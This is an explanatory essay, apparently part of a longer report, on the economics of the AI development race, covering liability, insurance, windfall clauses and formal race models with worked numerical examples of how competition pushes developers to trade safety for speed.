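If a failed gamble in the earlier winner-take-all market harms outsiders by 60, the expected harm is 0.7 × 60 = 42. If the developer had to pay for all of that harm, the gamble would be worth 30 − 42 = −12 to it, and it would choose the safe method. If it had only 10 to lose, its expected payment would be 0.7 × 10 = 7, and the gamble would be worth 30 − 7 = 23.

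A firm or person who cannot fully pay for the harm they cause is called judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs $100,000 like one that costs $30,000. Judgment-proof people and firms therefore take up too many dangerous activities and take too little care in them. In Shavell's example, an electric company with $100 million decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, then spends too little on making it safe.

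Shavell's model describes how much care a firm will take. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, and *h* the harm. Society wants to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*, but a firm whose assets *y* are less than *h* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*.

Suppose an accident does harm of 100 and has probability 1 / (1 + *x*), where *x* is the amount spent on care. Society's expected cost is lowest when care is 9, which reduces the risk to 10 percent and gives a total of 9 + 10 = 19. A firm with assets of only 16 can lose no more than that in an accident, so it chooses care of 3, which leaves a 25 percent risk. Society's expected cost rises to 3 + 25 = 28, but the firm's own expected cost is only 3 + 4 = 7.

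A lopsided prize makes the problem worse by giving a trailing firm a reason to gamble. If the firm is judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay the damages it might owe, it has too little to lose to be deterred.

In principle, limited assets can occasionally make a firm too careful. Shavell assumes that care takes effort rather than money, but if it costs money, a firm that expects an accident to bankrupt it would lose that money anyway if the accident happened. With a 20 percent chance of an accident, a dollar spent on care therefore costs the firm only 80 cents on average. This discount hardly matters for rare disasters, because with a 1 percent chance of an accident the dollar costs 99 cents. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* adds that excessive care is impossible when care makes an accident less harmful but not less likely.

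### What an established business has to lose

The developer may have more to lose than the money it could pay in court. Suppose its existing business is worth 50, known as its franchise value, and a failed gamble would destroy that business because customers would leave. The gamble is then worth 30 − 0.7 × 50 = −5, even if no court makes the developer pay.

Once the developer has something to lose, the size of the prize affects its choice:

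| What the developer loses if the gamble fails | Value of the gamble when the prize is 100 | Prize above which the gamble pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +30 | Any prize |
| 10, all it can pay towards the harm | +23 | 23 |
| An existing business worth 50 | −5 | 117 |
| 60, the full harm | −12 | 140 |

An existing business worth 50 deters the developer nearly as well as full liability does. But if the prize rose from 100 to 150, neither would be enough to deter it. Success in AI could give a developer a more valuable business to lose, but it could also lead the developer to expect a bigger prize.

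Franchise value makes a firm careful only if caution protects the business. Suppose customers will leave unless the developer has the best model. The safe method now loses the business for certain and is worth −50. The gamble saves the business 30 percent of the time and is still worth −5, so it is much better.

Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric modelled a firm that can go bankrupt either because profits are poor or because it has to pay for an accident. If accidents are the main threat, the firm may take more care than is efficient. If poor profits are the main threat, it takes less care than Shavell's judgment-proof firm, because each dollar it spends on safety brings bankruptcy closer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) summarises their work and applies the economics of insurance to frontier AI. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the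 paper.

By this reasoning, a profitable developer with loyal customers should be more careful than one that is losing money and depends on its next release to raise more. Trout adds that industry leaders describe the race to advanced AI as a contest over humanity's future. A developer that believes this might see coming second as close to failure, even if its business is profitable.

### Would strict liability repair the incentive?

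Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. This works well when the firm can pay. In the running example, the developer rejects the gamble even if it can't pay the full 60, as long as it has more than about 43 to lose. At 43, its expected loss (0.7 × 43) is slightly more than the expected prize of 30.

The main alternative is negligence, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Negligence can be more effective when the firm has limited assets. In the earlier example with a harm of 100, suppose the law requires the efficient level of care, which is 9.

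| Assets | Care under strict liability | Chance of an accident | Care under negligence | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 10% | 9 | 10% |
| 36 | 5 | 17% | 9 | 10% |
| 16 | 3 | 25% | 3 | 25% |

Under strict liability, the firm with assets of 36 does best by spending 5 on care and facing expected damages of 6. Under a negligence rule, it spends 9 on care to avoid damages. The firm with assets of 16 chooses to be negligent, because its expected cost is then 7, less than the 9 it would spend on proper care.

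Negligence also has weaknesses. A court has to decide what proper care would have been, which may be very difficult for a new kind of AI system. A firm that meets the standard pays nothing for accidents that still happen, so it may take up a dangerous activity that isn't worth the risk. And negligence's advantage over strict liability depends on Shavell's assumption that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence.

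Even a firm that can pay for all the harm it causes may take too much risk in a winner-take-all market, because strict liability makes it count the harm to outsiders but not the loss to its competitor. Suppose a gamble has a 30% chance of winning a prize of 100 and a 70% chance of failing and doing 40 of harm. With full liability, the gamble is worth 30 − 28 = 2 to the developer. But if 40 of the prize is business taken from the rival, society's expected gain is only 0.3 × 60 = 18, and its expected net loss is 28 − 18 = 10.

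### Would compulsory insurance help?

Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 could cause a $100,000 accident. If they bought full coverage, 70% of the premium would go toward damages they would never have had to pay. A firm that judges gambles only by their average payoff would buy no insurance.

The law can require insurance instead. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected payment is $1,000. If they have to buy $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000, so they are more likely to give up an activity that isn't worth its risk. They also have more reason to be careful, because cutting the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves them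 $500 in premiums, compared with $100 if they are uninsured.

This only works if the insurer can see how careful its customer is. Suppose the trailing developer has assets of 10 and must buy cover for the other 50 of harm. If the insurer knows which method the developer uses, the gamble adds 35 to the premium and 7 to the developer's expected loss from its own assets. The gamble is then worth 30 − 35 − 7 = −12 relative to the safe method, just as it would be with full liability. If the insurer can't tell and charges the same premium either way, the gamble is again worth 23 more than the safe method.

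Insurance can even reduce a firm's care when the insurer can't observe it. The firm risks less of its own money because the insurer will pay, and paying the premium leaves the firm with less to lose. Shavell therefore compares insurance with a rule that firms must hold a minimum amount of assets, which doesn't weaken the incentive to take care in this way. But the rule shuts out some firms whose activities would be worth the risk, so the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm.

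Trout thinks insurers could not only set premiums but also refuse to cover a developer, inspect its safety procedures, enforce their own safety codes and pay for safety research that benefits every customer. Insurers don't care which of their customers wins the race, so they have less reason than the developers to neglect such research. But Trout expects this to provide a minimum level of safety rather than the best level, because an accurate premium doesn't reduce the advantage of coming first.

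### Harms too large for anyone to pay

A firm held liable for harm can pay only what it has plus what its insurers can pay. Trout estimates that the largest commercial policies cover a few billion dollars each and that a company could combine policies to get at most about $20 billion in coverage. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which include many of the worst harms AI could cause.

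Trout compared this figure with developers' finances in mid-2025 and concluded that a sudden $20 billion bill would probably bankrupt many AI start-ups, though not Alphabet or Microsoft. The leading start-ups have since become far more valuable. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion in November 2026, and $20 billion is just over 1 percent of that. Compulsory insurance for that amount would add little to what Anthropic's owners already stand to lose, though it could matter a great deal for a small developer.

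If an AI start-up caused a disaster, its owners could lose nearly the whole $1.5 trillion valuation while the victims shared a much smaller sum. Much of the company's value lies in its software, reputation and staff. Customers might leave, and investors might refuse to provide more money. Researchers could move to a competitor, since California does not enforce agreements that forbid this. Franchise value can therefore discourage a developer from causing a disaster even when liability would not fully compensate the victims.

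Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a firm, neither franchise value nor liability gives the firm any reason to limit further damage. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion faces a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and could spend $1 billion on a safeguard that would reduce the harm from $10 trillion to $5 trillion. The safeguard would save society an expected $50 billion, but it is worth nothing to the firm's owners because the disaster would ruin them either way.

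Trout does not think judgment-proofness is the main problem for the largest developers. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents. This is only an intuition, but it fits the break-even prizes in the running example. If a developer expects a prize of trillions of dollars, risking tens of billions more will rarely change its decision.

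Governments may weaken the incentive further. If a disaster threatened an important industry, a government would probably help the victims and might also rescue the companies. Developers that expect this have less to fear from a disaster. Trout proposes requiring insurance against catastrophes and encouraging the largest developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch the others.

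No private insurer could cover human extinction, and no one would survive to file a claim. For disasters too large for private insurers, Trout has suggested that the government charge developers a premium based on the risk, which would work like a tax on dangerous activity. Developers would pay before any disaster, so the premium could reflect harms far larger than their assets. But the government would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened and tell careful developers from careless ones.

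## When does a race lead developers to trade safety for speed?

Liability and insurance change what a disaster costs a developer, but a cautious developer may still lose to a less cautious one. A developer that expects its rival to cut corners on safety may therefore do the same. Economists and AI researchers have built several formal models of how far this corner-cutting goes.

### How much safety can a leader afford?

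The best-known model, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

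Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. For a company, *e* is the extra payoff from winning rather than losing, as a share of what the winner gets, and need not involve any hostility.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake only by choosing less than *s* − *D*. Overtaking is then worth almost *s* − *D* to the rival, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival has no reason to overtake as long as

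*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which means *s* ≤ *D*/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than that.

With a lead of 0.3 and an *e* of 0.5, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.8 would be overtaken. The rival could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which would be worth nearly 0.5 to it, while losing would be worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6, winning and losing would both be worth 0.3 to the rival, so the leader would be secure, with a 40 percent chance of disaster. If *e* is 1, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3 to be secure, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. The teams and the technology are the same in both cases, so the larger prize accounts for the whole increase.

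Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Nobody knows how to measure a real developer's lead and its precautions on a single scale, so the percentages show whether the risk rises or falls and are not forecasts.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know every team's capability, only their own, or none at all. The table gives the results of their formulas when *e* is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2.

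| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing have no reason to reduce safety here. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it also takes on a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. Teams that know they are close behave very differently. If both know they are exactly level, they reduce safety to zero however small the prize, because either can win by being slightly less careful than the other.

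Extra teams usually add to the danger because they bring the top two closer together. In this example, the average gap between the top two is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Then only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. If *e* is 0.5 and capabilities range up to 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1 percent. Gan cites a newer model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed.

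The result on information is a weak argument for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can prevent the trust that agreements need. The teams in their model also choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other over time, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

### Promising to give the winnings away

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers, made before anyone is close to winning, to donate part of any extremely large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed it mainly to spread the benefits of AI and help people who lose their jobs. On the paper's suggested scale, a firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. A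 firm that made $5 trillion when world output was $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion, or just under 10 percent of its profit.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend Armstrong and colleagues' model by adding a promise that the winner will donate part of its profits. A firm that loses the race gets some benefit from these donations if they go to causes it values. This narrows the gap between losing and winning, so the leader can take more safety precautions.

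In the earlier example, the leader is ahead by 0.3 and *e* is 0.5. We now assume that both firms value a donated dollar at 60 cents, whoever donates it.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Value to the leader | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 36% | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 53% | 0% | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| All | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader does best by pledging about 53 percent of its winnings, the smallest share that makes full safety possible. It still comes out ahead because it no longer faces a 40 percent chance of getting nothing. A pledge of 10 percent, close to what O'Keefe and colleagues' scale would require in the $5 trillion case, makes little difference to safety.

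The benefit depends on firms valuing the money they donate. If they valued a donated dollar at nothing, the clause would reduce the value of winning and losing in the same proportion, and the leader would choose the same safety level as before. In this example, the leader would agree to a clause that ensured full safety only if it valued a donated dollar at 37.5 cents or more. A company run strictly for its shareholders might value it at less than that.

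Every competitor also has to sign, so Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only once all of them have joined. They find that firms rarely gain by leaving during the race, even after learning who is ahead, and that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. Leaving then would bring the danger back. Once a firm has won safely, it no longer faces that danger, so only the courts or concern for its reputation would make it pay. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about evasion and accept that taxing the profits might be better overall, but they argue that a clause needs the consent of only a few firms and could send money across borders.

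### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else to go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when developers release their models, whereas Armstrong and colleagues study how careful teams choose to be. In the paper's theory, each of two developers can release a model now or test it first and release it later. A model released now soon turns out to be safe or unsafe, and its developer can withdraw it if it is unsafe. A developer that releases a safe model first keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters.

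Suppose each model has a 55 percent chance of a serious flaw, and testing would always find it. A developer alone in the market earns 100 per period from a safe model and loses 100 on an unsafe one, while two developers that release together each get half these amounts. If one developer releases early, it loses an average of 55 − 45 = 10 in the first period. But if both models are safe, it keeps 80 percent of the later market instead of 50 percent.

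| | Unrelated flaws | Fully shared flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both models are safe | 20% | 45% |
| Expected later gain from an early release | 6.1 | 13.5 |
| First-period loss if the rival waits | 10 | 10 |
| First-period loss if the rival also releases early | 5 | 5 |

When the flaws are unrelated, a developer releases early only if it expects its rival to do so, which Choi and colleagues call fear of missing out. When the models share the same flaws, a developer releases early whatever it expects its rival to do, because a safe model is then certain to face a safe competitor later, which makes the head start worth more. Either way, the two developers lose 10 between them compared with waiting.

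Choi and colleagues think AI models are likely to share flaws, since developers use similar methods and build many products on a few underlying models. Sharing flaws makes much less difference when flaws are rare. If one model in ten were unsafe, the chance that two models were both safe would be 81 percent if their flaws were unrelated and 90 percent if they were shared.

Shared flaws can also have the opposite effect when testing is less reliable, because a rival's release then reveals whether one's own model is safe. Suppose the models share a flaw with probability 60 percent, testing finds it only 75 percent of the time, and the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. One developer's expected profits are then:

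| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Release early | 10 | 4 |
| Wait | 16 | 7 |

Each developer prefers to wait and let the other find out, so both wait and earn 7, although each would earn 10 if both released early.

This delay is longer than would maximize the developers' joint profit, but it may be better for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that if a disaster would do enough harm to society, and later gains don't count for much more than early ones, society is best off when neither developer releases early. They propose that liability rise with the possible harm but stay below the full amount, because developers also create benefits for customers that they can't charge for. If customers gain as much as the developer earns, the right liability is half the harm.

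Choi and colleagues assume that a developer can withdraw an unsafe model before it does more damage. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for open weights that thousands of people have already downloaded or a system that its developer can no longer control.

### Releasing at an expected loss

Economists use real-options theory to value the ability to wait before making an investment that can't be undone. Greater danger normally makes waiting more attractive, but Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it doesn't when a disaster would hurt everyone equally. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the same arithmetic applies to companies.

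Suppose two developers can each spend $10 billion to release a system that has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first to release it earns $50 billion and the other earns nothing. If it is not, a disaster costs each of them $200 billion.

| $ billion | Expected earnings | Cost of release | Expected loss from disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release first | 40 | −10 | −40 | −10 |
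| Let the rival release | 0 | 0 | −40 | −40 |

The developer expects to lose $10 billion by releasing but releases anyway, because letting the rival go first would be worse. The disaster costs the same in both rows, so it doesn't affect the choice. A developer will release any system worth more than $12.5 billion, since 80 percent of that covers the cost of release. But releasing has a positive expected value only if the system is worth more than $62.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If a disaster cost $400 billion, the upper limit would rise to $112.5 billion and the lower limit would stay the same.

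Developers can take more risk when each believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Going first then seems to prevent an expected loss of 0.1 × $200 billion = $20 billion. That exceeds the cost of release, so each developer would release even a system that earned nothing. For the same reason, Tan predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it led to new rules, and might even speed it up.

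One remedy is to give the runner-up part of the prize. A 40 percent share would raise the lower limit from $12.5 billion to $62.5 billion, so the danger is much smaller in a winner-take-most market. A share of about 44 percent would make the two developers wait until release was worthwhile for them jointly. Tan calls this the social planner's choice, but it counts only the developers' profits.

Alternatively, a regulator could require a deposit that a developer would forfeit by releasing a system without a safety certificate. To have the same effect, the deposit would have to be $400 billion, twice what each developer would lose in a disaster. Tan accepts that no developer could post twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits would still help. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) objects that remedies like these need an outside enforcer,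 which doesn't exist at the global level, and proposes a voluntary scheme funded by the race's own surplus.

The crucial assumption, in the table's second row, is that if one developer holds back, the other will release an equally dangerous system. If the rival also held back, waiting would be worth 0, which is better than losing $10 billion. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes the other will accelerate. The two results are compatible, and which one applies depends largely on whether developers can see and respond to each other's moves.

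### When cutting corners spreads by imitation

Developers may copy the strategies of successful competitors rather than calculate their own. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this using evolutionary game theory. In the model, some developers always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe developers work faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

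Suppose a quick race has a prize of 100, cutting corners on safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the chance of a setback is 60 percent. The extra speed raises the prize's value per month by half, so an unsafe developer racing a safe one averages 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 60.

| | Rival is safe | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Stay safe | 50 | 0 |
| Cut corners | 60 | 30 |

Developers do better by cutting corners whether or not their rivals do, so the practice spreads, and everyone ends up with a payoff of 30 instead of 50. At this speed, the dilemma exists when the chance of a setback is between 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, safe behaviour spreads without regulation. Below 33 percent, developers are better off if they all cut corners, and Han and colleagues conclude that enforcing safety would reduce welfare.

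That conclusion shouldn't carry much weight in policy, because "welfare" here means the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues get similar results when a setback also hurts the other developers in the race, but their measure of welfare leaves out people outside the race.

In a long race, developers depend more on income earned before the final prize, and they can lose some of it if they are caught cutting corners. Safe behaviour then usually prevails, sometimes even when faster work would benefit the developers more. In a short race, adding teams widens the range of risk levels that produce a dilemma, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the careful ones.

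### How realistic are the assumptions?

Most of these models assume that safety slows a developer down, which is true of some safety work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who delay a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. But other work, such as training an AI model not to give unqualified advice, can cost money without making the model less useful.

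If each unit of safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model reduced speed by only half a unit, the rival would have to give up twice as much safety to make up the same lead. The leader could then choose a safety level of 2*D*/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an *e* of 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 70 to 40 percent. With the same lead and an *e* of 0.5, it would fall from 40 percent to zero. Faster safety tests could therefore reduce the danger even if the prize stayed the same.

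The assumption of a single finish line fits today's market poorly, because a developer that loses one round can win the next. This lowers *e*, but close competition also lowers *D*. A developer that is 0.05 ahead with an *e* of 0.1 can maintain a safety level of 0.5, the same as one that is 0.5 ahead with an *e* of 1. Repeated rounds also give a developer a reputation to protect, which a model of a single race leaves out. Han and colleagues acknowledge that human-level AI would probably require solving several problems on different timescales. A single finish line would be more realistic if the first developer to automate research gained a permanent lead by doing so.

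The race models also leave out customers who will pay for safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers a developer that sells access to its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay for a safer model. Competition between such businesses generally makes them spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits.

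The developer may still spend too little on safety. Suppose extra safety training would cost it $8 million and save its customers $12 million in accident costs. If it can recover only half of that saving through higher fees, it would lose $2 million, so it skips the training. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum would increase safety spending, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

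Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. A travel agency has good reason to pay for a chatbot that gives correct advice, but little reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital.

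## Would fewer rivals or a smaller prize reduce the danger?

If racing makes developers less careful, a government could try to reduce the number of competitors or how much the winner gains. Two economic models from 2026 suggest that either change could reduce the danger considerably. But in an older model, adding competitors makes a race safer, and supporters of competition argue that a small group of powerful firms creates other dangers.

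### Splitting the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AI causes a disaster that would hurt every firm. The more a firm puts into safety, the slower it moves.

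If more firms share the same total resources, each one puts a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

Extra firms also make the race less worthwhile for everyone in it. In this invented example, winning is worth 100, each firm loses 100 if there is a disaster, and the chance of disaster rises with the number of firms as shown below.

| Firms | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected winnings | Each firm's expected loss | Total |
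|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 5 | 30% | 14 | 30 | −16 |

With more than three firms, each would be better off if nobody ever built AGI, yet they all keep racing. As with Tan's developers, a firm that held back would still suffer if a competitor caused a disaster.

In a summary, UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, suggests that this helps explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions. Rules that bind everyone would let them slow down without falling behind. Other motives could also explain this behaviour, such as wanting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

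Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it also makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number (three in the example), and more dangerous when there are more.

One way to understand this is through the delay that safety work causes. Suppose moving some staff from speed to safety lengthens the time to AGI by a tenth. The delay is a year if AGI is ten years away, but only six months if doubling firms' resources has brought AGI to five years away. When there are few firms, AGI is worth having on average, so delay is a drawback of safety work, and the extra resources halve that drawback. With many firms, each would on average be better off without AGI, so delay becomes a benefit of safety work, which the extra resources also halve.

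Restricting developers' access to chips could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms, because AGI would arrive later but be more dangerous. But nobody knows the critical number of firms for the real industry, so it is hard to say whether restricting chips would help or hurt. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A public project that put safety first could also help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more cautious.

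### What a month of delay is worth

Gan models a similar race numerically. Three developers go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time to prepare for each new level of capability.

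Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the risk from every month of the takeoff period. If the total is *H*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A cumulative hazard of 1 percent means roughly a 1 percent chance of disaster, and one of 139 percent means a 75 percent chance.

How much safer would a month's delay have to make things before a racing developer accepted it? Suppose each developer's business will be worth $100 billion at the end of the takeoff period, and the winner gets another $300 billion. Three equal developers each have a one-in-three chance of winning, so each expects $200 billion. Finishing a month earlier than planned has two benefits for a developer:

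- It gets its money a month sooner, which is worth about $0.5 billion at a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month.
- It is more likely to win. With Gan's numbers, a one-month lead raises a developer's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 35 percent, which is worth about $5 billion.

The month is worth $5.5 billion in total, or 2.75 percent of the $200 billion. The developer would give up the month only if its own delay cut the cumulative hazard by at least 2.75 percent. Each developer causes a third of the hazard, so one developer's delay removes a third as much hazard as a delay by all three. The racing developers would therefore delay only if a month's delay by all three cut the hazard by at least 8.25 percent (3 × 2.75).

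For any number of developers *N*, the required cut is

*Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *k* measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and *p* is the prize as a share of the developers' combined value. In the example, *p* is 300 / (300 + 3 × 100) = 0.5 and *k* is 7.5 percent, so the formula gives 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%.

If a rule slows all three developers equally, their chances of winning stay the same and they all benefit from the full reduction in hazard. They would then accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent, one thirty-third of what they would require without the rule.

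### Comparing the two remedies

The table shows the outcomes that Gan calculates. The row for three racing developers is an assumption, and the model produces the others.

| Situation | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
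| Three, with a lead half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three, with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing one of three developers lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to 53 percent. Cutting the winner's extra $300 billion to $100 billion lowers it to about 49 percent. Making a lead half as decisive has nearly the same effect, because the formula multiplies *k* by *p*. A lead would be less decisive if customers readily switched to whichever model was best at the time. The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues analyse would be one way to shrink the prize.

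Neither remedy reduces the danger nearly as much as the common rule, but the rule works that well only if it delays developers for a very long time. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a developer that halves its research share finishes only about four months later. To stretch development from 18 months to almost six years, developers would have to spend less than a thousandth of their computing power on making models more capable. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the chance of disaster would be 47 percent, only slightly lower than with the smaller prize.

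The comparison between three developers and two in Gan's model also differs from a merger. Removing a developer removes its chips, but a merged company would have both companies' chips. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed, so their model is a better guide to mergers.

### How much of the danger comes from the prize?

Developers in Gan's model go too fast because speed helps them win and because each counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The next table shows what happens when one or both of these reasons is missing. Each cell gives the cut in hazard that developers require before accepting a month's delay, followed by the chance of disaster.

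| | Each counts a third of the hazard it adds | Each counts all of the hazard it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed helps a developer win | 8.25%, 75% | 2.75%, 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75%, 12% | 0.25%, 6% |

Removing the reward for speed while developers still count only part of the hazard they add lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to 12 percent. That closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. If developers already counted all of the hazard they added, removing the reward would lower the chance from 33 to 6 percent, only 39 percent of the gap. The results differ because the reward for speed and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects: a developer that counts a third of the hazard requires three times as large a cut, whatever it gains from speed. Both figures describe the model fairly, so neither should be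 quoted as the prize's share of the danger. Gan also reports their average, 65 percent.

A more serious problem is that Gan did not measure how decisive a lead is. Gan assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research and then chose the value of *k* that made them do so. At that speed a month's delay cuts the hazard by 8.25 percent, and impatience and the shared hazard can explain only 0.75 percent. The model attributes the remaining 7.5 percent to the prize because it includes no other explanation. It would still attribute developers' speed to the prize if they hurried because they feared foreign competitors or thought the risk was small, so it shows how a prize could drive a race but can't prove that one does.

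The 75 percent chance of disaster is also an assumption. Gan took it, along with the 18-month takeoff period, from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting chance is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and the prize accounts for either 69 or 20 percent of the gap, depending on the order in which the factors are considered.

If the risk is below about 12 percent, developers in the model race even without a prize. They spend more than half their computing power on research even if speed has no effect on who wins, because they are impatient and count only a third of the hazard. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe were between 5 and 10 percent. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, which Gan expects to be riskier, but a developer acts on its own estimate. A developer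 that put the risk at 10 percent would not slow down much if the prize shrank.

The benefits of delay also depend on progress in safety research. In the model, each year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the later hazard by almost two-thirds. Without that progress, going slower would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the developers down. Someone who doubts that another year of research would make AI much safer has good reason to doubt Gan's 6 percent figure.

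Gan leaves out several things that could change the results in either direction. Each developer picks one research share for the whole takeoff period, so it can't speed up when a competitor gets close or slow down when it is far ahead. The payoffs also exclude what developers earn from customers along the way. A developer that depended on those earnings might keep more of its chips for serving customers, which would slow its research, or it might do more research because it needed better models to keep them.

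### Restraint, safety spending and open research

One developer's caution reduces the danger much less than a rule for everybody. If one of the three cuts its research to the common-rule level of 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of disaster falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of the one the common rule brings.

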